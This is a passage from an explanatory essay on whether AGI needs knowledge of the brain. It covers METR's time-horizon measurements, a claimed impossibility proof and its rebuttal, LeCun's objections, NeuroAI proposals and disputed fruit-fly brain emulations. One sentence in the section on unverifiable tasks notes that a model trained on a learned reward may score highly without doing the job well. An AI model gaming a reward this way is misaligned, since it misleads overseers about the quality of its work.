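where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance falls. If k is 1, a model has an 80% chance at tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance at tasks four times as long. The horizon does not measure how long a model works, and a model with a ten-hour horizon cannot be trusted with every ten-hour job.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended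 ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Two independent checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, such an error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

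Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal stretches of a straight line on METR's chart can thus represent different amounts of progress.

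METR has also reviewed internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to study how fast its models are improving, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that number very uncertain. It saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold the company back in the next 12 months, but had no confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

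Language models trained with reinforcement learning reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its problems are new and very difficult, but the organisers already know a solution to each one. Research mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth attempting, and may spend years on one that has no solution.

All these results come from training on data and reward, and none required a discovery about the brain. They support the case for machine learning, but they mostly involve tasks with answers that somebody can check.

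### When nobody can check the answer

Success on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. A benchmark usually needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so it tends to leave out messier ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such tests with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

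Models show a similar weakness on METR's newer tasks. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm.

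Engineers have partial answers. They can train a second network to predict which outputs human experts would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward, although a model trained this way may learn to get high scores from that network without doing the job well. They can also hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will spread to others. Horizons are still growing on the tasks that METR can score, but nobody knows how far that progress carries over to other tasks.

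Ignorance of the brain is most likely to matter here. People learn good judgement from rare and delayed feedback, so if engineers cannot find a better training signal, it would help to know how the brain does this.

### A proof that AGI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and other cognitive and computer scientists (2024) claim to have ruled out the whole approach mathematically. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They give her better conditions than any real engineer has. Her data contain no errors, she can have as many examples as she has time to collect, and she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

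They also set her a very low standard. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. For every situation, some set of behaviours, B_s, out of all possible behaviours, B, counts as human-like. Her program, A, has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink, but not too quickly, as the length n of a situation's description increases. If two of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

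van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. Growth of this kind soon becomes hopeless. If the work doubled with every extra bit, a 100-bit problem would take about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years.

Their proof relies on an earlier result about a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives example inputs, each paired with a 0 or a 1, and must work out which of two cases is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every answer correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that, on standard assumptions, no fast method can tell these cases apart. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning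 method. Anyone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second would almost certainly be true. Her method would therefore tell the cases apart quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so it cannot exist if those assumptions hold.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until somebody tests it rigorously. They say that this fits experience, since impressive systems do keep making errors that people would not.

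The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in the argument. In the proof, the learning method's examples come from Perfect-vs-Chance and could follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern. Dr Ingenia has to learn only the pattern of human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar.

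He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with another task. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to categorise the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Neural networks have done that since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning the trivial task of telling bright images from dark ones.

Defenders of the proof could try to show that human behaviour contains patterns that are impossible to learn. A person with pen and paper can follow a very wide range of procedures, possibly including some that can't feasibly be worked out from their results, as in cryptography. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, and that the training data might also include the written steps or code for a procedure. A repaired proof would also have to deal with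 inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system better at some patterns than others, such as convolution, which suits images.

Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, but it leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable, and he does not claim to have settled that. Children offer some evidence that it is learnable, because they come to behave like other people after limited experience. But evolution has shaped the brain they start with, and artificial networks might lack its inductive biases.

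The proof also concerns imitation. A system rewarded for correct proofs or working code does not have to behave as a person would. AGI in the cognitive sense requires a system to match people's abilities, not their habits or mistakes.

### LeCun's doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

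(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Models trained with reinforcement learning often do recover. Patel describes how a model working on a mathematics problem will abandon a bad approach and start again. The growth in time horizons also suggests that errors do not build up as quickly as the formula predicts, because longer tasks generally take more tokens.

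LeCun's other main argument is harder to answer. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system needs an internal model of how the world changes to plan its actions. Sutton told Patel something similar, and Patel replied that predicting so much text must require some model of the world. The two sides partly disagree about what counts as such a model. A language model can describe what happens when a glass falls off a table, but that doesn't show it could predict the path of a particular glass well enough to catch it. This weakness matters most for robots, and so for definitions of AGI that require a body. It matters less for cognitive AGI, except in tasks that involve reasoning about objects and space.

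In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed a different design, which would learn partly from video. It would predict the important features of what comes next instead of every pixel, and use those predictions to plan. He was trying to match how efficiently people and animals learn, so he treats the brain as evidence of what is possible. But the design consists of artificial neural networks that engineers would train by gradient descent.

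## The case that AI needs principles from the brain, not a copy

LeCun's proposal belongs to NeuroAI, which lies between copying the brain and ignoring it. Its supporters agree that an intelligent machine can be built without simulating neurons. But they think current AI lacks abilities that even simple animals have, and that the quickest way to get them is to learn what method brains use and program it. For example, they would want to know how an animal adds a new memory without losing old ones, but not which synapses hold the memory. On this view, ignorance of the brain slows AI down, but less than Allen and Greaves thought, because a few principles might be enough.

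In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on NeuroAI for about 70 researchers and programme managers. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper based on the workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) name three gaps in current AI: it cannot interact with the physical world, it stops learning once its makers release it, and it uses too much energy and data. They think larger versions of today's systems are unlikely to close these gaps. They give no date for AGI, and say their plan would be useful whether present methods stall in three years or in 15. They are asking for investment in their own field, which is a reason to check their claims.

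Inefficiency is the weakest of the three reasons to think AGI is distant. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing separate and use a lot of energy moving data between them, and a typical language model multiplies by billions of weights whatever the input. In a brain, the same cells store and process information, and most of them are silent at any moment. Zador and colleagues want chips that work this way and compute only when a spike arrives. Enlarging today's networks increases the energy they use. But a wasteful machine can still be general, so inefficiency delays AGI only if the power or data becomes unaffordable.

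### Acting in the physical world

Zador and colleagues write that an AI system can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. Language models learn from material that people have collected. A robot has to act continuously, with incomplete information from its sensors and objects it has never touched, and it cannot undo a mistake such as dropping a plate. Training on more text provides no practice at this. A child who learns the word "heavy" has already spent months picking things up, while a language model has learned only which words tend to appear near it.

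Zador and colleagues propose two principles from animals. One is to design the body and its controller together, since bodies and brains evolved together and the body helps control movement. Tendons store and release energy as an animal runs, which leaves the nervous system less to control. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre. Most robots are rigid, and typically one team designs the body while another writes the control software. The other principle is to learn by predicting the effects of one's own actions and correcting the prediction when it is wrong. They suggest training robots in the order that infants learn, first by watching, then by discovering what their own movements cause, and then by experimenting.

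The claim that AI cannot interact with the physical world is too strong if taken literally. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, although self-driving cars still fail in unusual situations, sometimes fatally. Zador and colleagues give examples of tasks for household robots, such as making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, but no test results, so their paper doesn't show how close the best robots of 2026 are to doing these tasks or how quickly they are improving. It also doesn't show that machine learning would fail if robots had as much experience to learn from as language models have text. Their own plan includes fleets of robots that pool what they learn.

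In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a longer report on the workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further and hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body. One of their reasons is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. But these agents also share traits that nobody thinks AGI requires, such as breathing. Fellous and colleagues note that not everyone agrees a body is necessary, and that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence. This is a large concession, because simulated intelligence would be enough for cognitive AGI.

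### Learning after training ends

A doctor learns from every patient, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release until its makers train it again. Making the model larger doesn't change this. Engineers work around the problem by letting the model look up documents, enlarging its context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new material. Zador and colleagues object that the first two leave the weights unchanged and that fine-tuning damages what the model had already learned.

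The evidence supports them on this gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in 2025, and in April 2026 Hassabis still listed continuous learning among AI's unsolved problems. However, METR's time horizons grew quickly during the same period, so fixed weights have not stopped progress on the kinds of tasks METR can score. It is unclear whether AGI needs changing weights or could manage with very good notes. A surgeon can use notes to recall what went wrong last time, but reading notes is not enough to become a good surgeon.

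New learning damages old learning because a network stores everything in the same weights. Suppose a network has two weights and calculates

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The network has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and both its weights, w₁ and w₂, are 1. Now it has to learn that the inputs (1, 0) should give 0. If engineers train it on the new fact alone, w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 1, so it gets the new fact right but now gives 1 for the old inputs. If they alternate between the two facts, the weights settle at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, and both outputs are correct. The network can keep its old knowledge, but only if engineers keep training it on the old fact.

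According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland and others set out in 1995, the brain handles this with two stores that learn at different speeds:

1. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an episode after one or a few exposures. Each episode activates a small set of cells that overlaps little with the sets for other episodes, so a new memory barely disturbs the old ones.
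2. The neocortex changes its connections only slightly each time. One episode is too little to teach it much or to damage what it knows.
3. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes. The cortex gets many small lessons, mixed with older material, and gradually picks out what the episodes have in common.
4. The general knowledge ends up in the cortex, while the brain lets go of many details that it is unlikely to need.

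Someone who drives to work needs the hippocampus to remember where they parked today. Over several months, the cortex learns that the spaces near the door are usually full by nine.

Neuromodulators also affect whether synapses change and by how much. Dopamine, for example, does this by signaling whether a reward was larger or smaller than expected.

Engineers can use replay without a map of the hippocampus. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned to play Atari games partly by storing past moments of play and training on random samples of them. But 30 years after McClelland's paper, Fellous and colleagues report that attempts to make language models learn continually still degrade their original training. Knowing the principle has not been enough, because a working system also has to choose which memories to replay and how far to change the weights. Neuroscientists cannot yet fully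 explain how the brain does either.

Zador and colleagues also want AI to have layers of control that work at different speeds, as the nervous system does. Their example is the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head turns, which takes about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. New glasses change how far the eyes need to move, so the image slips across the retina. The cerebellum detects the slip and corrects the reflex over hours or days, and the new setting then moves to the brainstem, which can apply it quickly. A robot built on this pattern could have simple lower layers that engineers can prove safe, and upper layers that learn.

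### Goals that evolution set

Marblestone suspects that the brain has many specialised loss functions, but these could not have evolved to respond specifically to things that did not yet exist. He told Patel that he would feel ashamed if LeCun heard him describe LeCun's ideas badly on a podcast, yet no gene can refer to podcasts or to LeCun. To explain such reactions, Marblestone draws on Byrnes's theory that the brain has two parts. A learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate responses and rewards.

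Marblestone used the fear of spiders to explain how the two might connect:

1. The superior colliculus, an old visual area in the brainstem, detects something small and dark moving fast towards the body. It responds to these crude features and has no concept of a spider.
2. Neurons in the steering subsystem make the person flinch, and the flinch counts as a negative reward.
3. Other neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receive signals from the cortex and learn to predict the flinch from what the cortex was doing a moment earlier. The flinch itself provides the correct answer.
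4. The cortex has by now formed a concept of spiders, which becomes active when the person sees one or hears the word. It is often active just before a flinch, so the predictor gives it a large weight.
5. Somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." The word activates the concept, the concept activates the predictor, and the predictor sets off the innate alarm, though the superior colliculus has detected nothing.

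The predictor could learn much as the one-weight network did. Whenever it fails to predict a flinch, the weights of its active inputs go up, and whenever it predicts one that doesn't come, they go down. The concept of a kitchen is often active when the person doesn't flinch, so it ends up with little weight.

This arrangement would take up little room in the genome, which needs to specify only the crude detector, the flinch and the instruction to predict the flinch. Evolution could reuse the method for other things worth predicting, such as whether the person is about to taste salt or is talking to a friend.

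Marblestone finds some support in recent catalogues of brain cells, mostly from mice. The regions he assigns to the steering subsystem have many more unusual cell types than the cortex. He would expect this if genes have to wire specific innate circuits, since the cells need different surface proteins to find the right partners. But these regions also control hunger, body temperature and hormones, which might require a variety of cells anyway. There is more direct evidence from flies, whose learning centre uses particular dopamine signals to train particular groups of neurons to link sensations with food or harm.

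Marblestone calls the theory very speculative, and nobody has yet found the brain's loss functions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which Marblestone co-wrote, proposes research to find them. One method is to observe an animal's behaviour and infer the rewards that would explain it. The paper describes many of its proposals as embryonic.

If the theory is right, engineers should spend more effort on what they train networks to do and less on the design of the networks. But simple training goals have already taken AI further than Marblestone expected. He told Patel that the reinforcement learning that companies use on language models is crude even by the standards of ten years earlier, because it has no value function, an estimate of the long-run reward that each choice will bring. He added that it was "kind of crazy that this is working".

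### What fits in a genome

Whatever evolution gives a newborn brain has to pass through its genes. The human genome holds six billion bits (3 billion base pairs, at 2 bits each), far too few to list every connection in a human brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little more than 100 billion. A list giving the target of every synapse would therefore need

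10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

The list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if genes did nothing except wire the brain. (Zador says at least a million times, which is slightly more than his own figures imply.) Small animals don't have this problem. The worm's 302 neurons have about 91,000 possible one-way connections, and its genome has room to list them all more than 2,000 times.

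A human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a wiring diagram. Rules can be very short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

Zador also argues that animals owe much of their ability to these inherited rules, and less to clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and young mice raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. He concludes that engineers should look for better starting networks, which could learn from fewer examples.

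The arithmetic alone doesn't support that conclusion. A genome too small to hold a wiring diagram could contain compact rules for innate skills or, equally well, a recipe for a nearly blank network and a good way of learning. The case for innate skills rests on what newborn animals can do, and Zador admits that people are unusual in spending so long learning. The argument also doesn't show that engineers need evolution's rules. As Zador points out, training an artificial network takes the place of both evolution and a lifetime's learning. It was therefore unfair of Zador and colleagues to later compare the data a network needs with what one child experiences without also counting the experience of the child's ancestors.

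Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. They used a large network, with about 600,000 weights, that learns to recognise handwritten digits, and a small one, with about 2,000 weights, that represented the genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, restarted the large network from the weights the small one produced, and repeated the cycle.

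With weights set by the small network, the large network could read 94% of new digits correctly without further training. Ordinary training from random weights reached 98%. An even smaller "genome", about a thousandth the size of the network it described, gave 79%. A short set of rules can therefore encode a useful skill, although a human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring several hundred times more.

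The experiment gave less support to the hope that such a start makes learning faster. On colour photographs, the network started ahead of one with random weights but then improved at the same rate. A network trained on digits learned to classify pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than an untrained one, perhaps because it first had to unlearn the digits. Transfer from the photographs to images of house numbers worked better, and there the first layers set by the small network sped up learning.

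### An artificial beaver

In the original Turing test, a machine passes if a judge who talks with it cannot tell it from a person. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes an embodied Turing test, which a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour cannot be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies, move on to fish, rodents and primates, and compare each machine with recordings of real animals. LeCun, Lillicrap, Kording and Marblestone also co-wrote the paper.

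The test measures behaviour, so a machine could pass it without copying the brain's wiring. It starts with animals because they have been moving and perceiving for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The paper concludes that matching animals' perception and movement would be a considerably larger step than going from there to human intelligence.

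Engineers have not had to follow evolution's order, though. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and that a mouse was a sensible first goal. Nobody has yet built a machine that matches a mouse, but six years later GPT-5 earned full marks for reading, writing and mathematics. The embodied test is still a good measure of progress towards AGI that needs a body, but it is a poor guide to when cognitive AGI will arrive, because a machine can be very good at cognitive tasks and hopeless at physical ones.

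Zador and colleagues set out a longer programme in 2026, of which these are some of the goals:

| Aim | Within 5 years | In 5 to 10 years | In 10 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in the world | Robots with an equivalent of pain, so that they avoid damage | Robots that predict the results of their actions; fleets that share experience | Robots that cope with novelty in ordinary human surroundings |
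| Learning | Several memory systems that work at different speeds | Networks that begin with useful structure instead of random weights | Systems that learn for years without getting worse |
| Efficiency | Wider uses for the AI chips in smartphones | Three-dimensional chips that combine memory and processing | A supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt |

AGI would arrive between about 2036 and 2046 if it has to learn continually for years and only this programme can make that possible. The workshop paper doesn't claim that this programme is the only way, and engineers might find another method first.

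The programme also calls for some copying, with a coarse digital twin of a mouse's brain within five years, a primate's within ten and a working human one within 20. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 expected emulations of mice and people much later, but they were asked about a much stricter standard. Zador and colleagues want the twins partly to find principles that nobody could work out from theory alone.

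### Who learned from whom

Zador and colleagues expect the next big ideas in AI to come from neuroscience because, they say, the earlier ones did. They cite convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning and attention, among others, and say engineers took each from a specific finding. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, examined the first two and found a much looser connection to neuroscience.

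Convolutional networks are based on work by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that each cell they recorded in cats' visual cortex responds to light in its own small part of the view. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this pattern in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and others trained a practical version with backpropagation. Convolution applies the same weights to every part of an image, whereas the patches that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in shape. The engineers did well partly because of this departure from the brain. Gershman points out that treating every part of the image alike, though unrealistic, was very useful because it left far fewer numbers to learn.

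Temporal-difference learning is a way of learning to predict reward without waiting for the final result. The program compares successive estimates:

error = reward now + γ × next estimate − current estimate

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a program playing a game estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and after one more move at 70%. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, the error is 0.2, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier position at once.

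Psychology deserves more credit for this method than neuroscience does. Sutton and Andrew Barto, who were interested in how animals learn, developed it in the 1980s. Their 1981 and 1990 papers on animal learning drew on largely the same evidence, but only the second used temporal-difference learning. Gershman infers that the algorithm came from a change in their understanding of the engineering problem, not from the animal data. The best-known evidence that dopamine neurons signal a similar error came later, in 1997. Zador and colleagues claim that engineers extracted the idea from a finding about the brain, but they contradict this by also saying that Sutton and Barto reached it independently.

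Attention lets a network weight parts of its input by how much they matter for the next step. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in 2014, because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. The 2023 NeuroAI paper says only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" the technique.

The workshop paper claims that industry expanded these ideas but did not originate them, which is also doubtful. Fukushima worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK and LeCun for Bell Labs, and Google researchers led the work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

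Neuroscience has still been useful. Hassabis et al. (2017) describe it in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* as a source of ideas that complements mathematics and logic. *Brain-inspired learning in artificial neural networks* (2023) supports closer ties between the fields but acknowledges that neuroscience has rarely given engineers ready-made solutions and has more often raised interesting questions. Potter also had trouble naming examples.

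Gershman thinks neuroscience is most helpful as a check. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find something like it in the brain, the method is probably on the right track. This fits Marblestone's belief that the dopamine findings were part of the reason DeepMind pursued temporal-difference learning. Better tools, such as complete wiring maps of flies, may allow neuroscience to contribute more than it has, but its record does not show that AI's next advance depends on it.

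### Language and thought

Zador and colleagues also suggest that systems built around language may have limits that language tests will not reveal, because the brain handles language and reasoning in separate places. They cite work by Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took part in the workshop.

There is good evidence that the brain handles language and reasoning largely separately. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. In scans of healthy people, the language areas respond strongly to sentences and very little to sums or logic puzzles.

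But a language model is not limited to the jobs that the brain's language areas do. It is called a language model because engineers first train it to predict text. The people who wrote that text used their whole brains, so learning to predict it can teach a network to reason as well as to write. If separating language from reasoning helps, training could even produce that separation within one network.

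The gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad is also evidence against a low limit on how well these models can reason. Fellous and colleagues accept that the models can do some kinds of reasoning, but say they can still fail when a task is changed in small ways that would not trouble a person.

The argument is stronger for kinds of thought people rarely put into words, such as judging whether a sofa will fit round a bend in the stairs. LeCun's complaint about text applies here, though many current systems also train on pictures and video. To show that language models have a limit that matters for cognitive AGI, researchers would have to find a mental task that the models still do poorly however much engineers enlarge and train them. Brain scans may help researchers decide where to look.

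## Whether a copied wiring diagram yields the behaviour

Supporters of brain emulation expect a copy of a brain's wiring to behave like the animal once the copy includes enough detail. Supporters of machine learning can reply that training produces the same behaviour from many starting points, so the wiring may add nothing. In 2026 several teams connected a brain's wiring to a simulated fly's body. Their results are hard to interpret because most of the teams also used training, and emulation and machine learning have different standards.

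| | Brain simulation | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the settings come from | Measurements of cells and synapses, with estimates for whatever nobody has measured | Training on data or reward |
| What counts as success | The model's parts do what the animal's parts do | The system does its task well |
| What a failure teaches | The model lacks something the animal has, or has it wrong, but it may be unclear what | The data, the reward or the network's design needs to change |
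| What people can copy or edit | The whole program, and single neurons that have counterparts in the animal | The whole program, and single weights, but these have no counterparts in an animal, so engineers mostly retrain |

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* uses a maze to explain how the standard for success differs between machine learning and brain emulation. A program trained by reinforcement learning succeeds if it gets through the maze efficiently, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation's neurons are supposed to fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the animal's, so finishing faster than the animal does not count in its favour. The foundation, which supports research on brain emulation, was criticising a company that it thought had judged an emulation by the standard for machine learning.

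### Eon's fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate, while dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered beside it. On 8 March the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that Eon had "uploaded" a fruit fly.

Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from only four ingredients: the map of connections, the number of synapses in each, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. He took this as a sign that the wiring matters more than the details of each neuron. But 91% is also the share of predictions that Shiu and colleagues got right in 2024 with a brain model that had no body, and Eon has not explained how the figure would apply to the fly in the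 video.

Two days later, Eon Systems described its methods in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calling the project an integration of existing parts. The parts were the 2024 brain model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon; Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system; and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that another group had built from an X-ray scan of a fly.

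The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust gathers on the antennae, for example, the program switches on the touch-sensitive neurons there. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. If this activates the neurons that trigger grooming, the program sends a command to a controller, separate software that moves the legs through the cleaning motion. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensors send back the result, and the cycle repeats. Two types of neuron steer the fly in the same way, a third sets its forward speed, and MN9, the motor neuron from the 2024 tests, controls feeding. A real fly's brain sends commands to its body through more than 1,000 neurons.

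The simulated fly's ability to walk came from controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies, not from the brain model. These controllers came from NeuroMechFly with slight changes. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly a neuron's activity affected the body, for example how sharply the fly turned. The company also admitted that activity in the visual system was "decorative", since it hardly affected what the fly did.

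Eon compared its approach to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to predict a car's path, but Eon did not simulate the fly's nerve cord, which largely controls walking. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* notes that a living fly uses about 15,000 neurons there to turn such commands into leg movements. A simple script could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk.

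The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body with a built-in gait can turn noisy or badly timed signals into regular steps, and so hide the brain model's mistakes. The fly also encountered food and dust one at a time, so it may never have had to choose between two actions.

Both critics objected mainly to the word "upload", which suggests that a particular animal now exists in a computer, and neither dismissed the engineering. Andregg told *The Verge* that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope replied that the 2024 brain model would then have been a partial upload before Eon did anything with it. Andregg had mentioned some limits in his announcement, including that Eon could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the model cannot form long-term memories. Shiu conceded more, saying in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions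 about connectome models*, "I think it’s fair to say that this is not a full blown copy." He suggested "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

Outsiders could not test the system because Eon released code for the brain model but not for its link to the body, which was the new part, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that without those details it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. The best evidence that a fly's wiring can predict its behaviour is still the 2024 comparison with living flies.

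### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that the body of a fly can walk realistically when joined to the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*. The team, neuroscientists at the University of Washington, had started the project in December, but Bing Brunton hurried to finish it when Eon's video appeared. Eon had approached her and her colleague John Tuthill about working together a year earlier, but nothing came of it.

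The researchers set the strength of each of the worm's connections based on its number of synapses, and made it positive or negative according to the neurotransmitter. They did not train these strengths. The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The researchers mixed those signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else.

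An artificial neural network connects the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. It reduces the motor neurons' activity to 16 numbers and turns those into forces for 42 actuators, the simulated motors that move the legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted this network until the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies.

The fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a real fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. The activity of the worm's neurons rose and fell with each step because the moving legs were driving it. The trained network could then turn those rhythmic signals into the next movement.

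A walk like this says little about the brain model because it is likely whether or not the model is right. The general rule is

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of passing if the model is right ÷ chance of passing if it is wrong)

Suppose someone thinks a brain model has a 50% chance of being right, and that a right model would walk well 95% of the time and a wrong one 90%. Seeing the model walk well then raises the probability that it is right only to about 51%. The sphinx shows that a badly wrong model can still pass, though we can't get the true percentages from it. The 2024 fly tests, by contrast, included a shuffled version of the model, which almost always failed. They couldn't rule out every wrong model, but they showed that the wiring mattered.

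An engineer who only wants the fly to walk can count the sphinx as a success, but neuroscientists learn almost nothing from it about worms or flies, which is what Brunton and colleagues wanted to show.

The journal *eLife* published Brunton and colleagues' paper with three critical reviews. All three reviewers welcomed the warning, but the first complained that the researchers had left out an obvious control. They claim that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning takes place in the trained network, but they didn't test one. They also didn't shuffle the worm's connections or replace the worm with a simpler source of changing signals.

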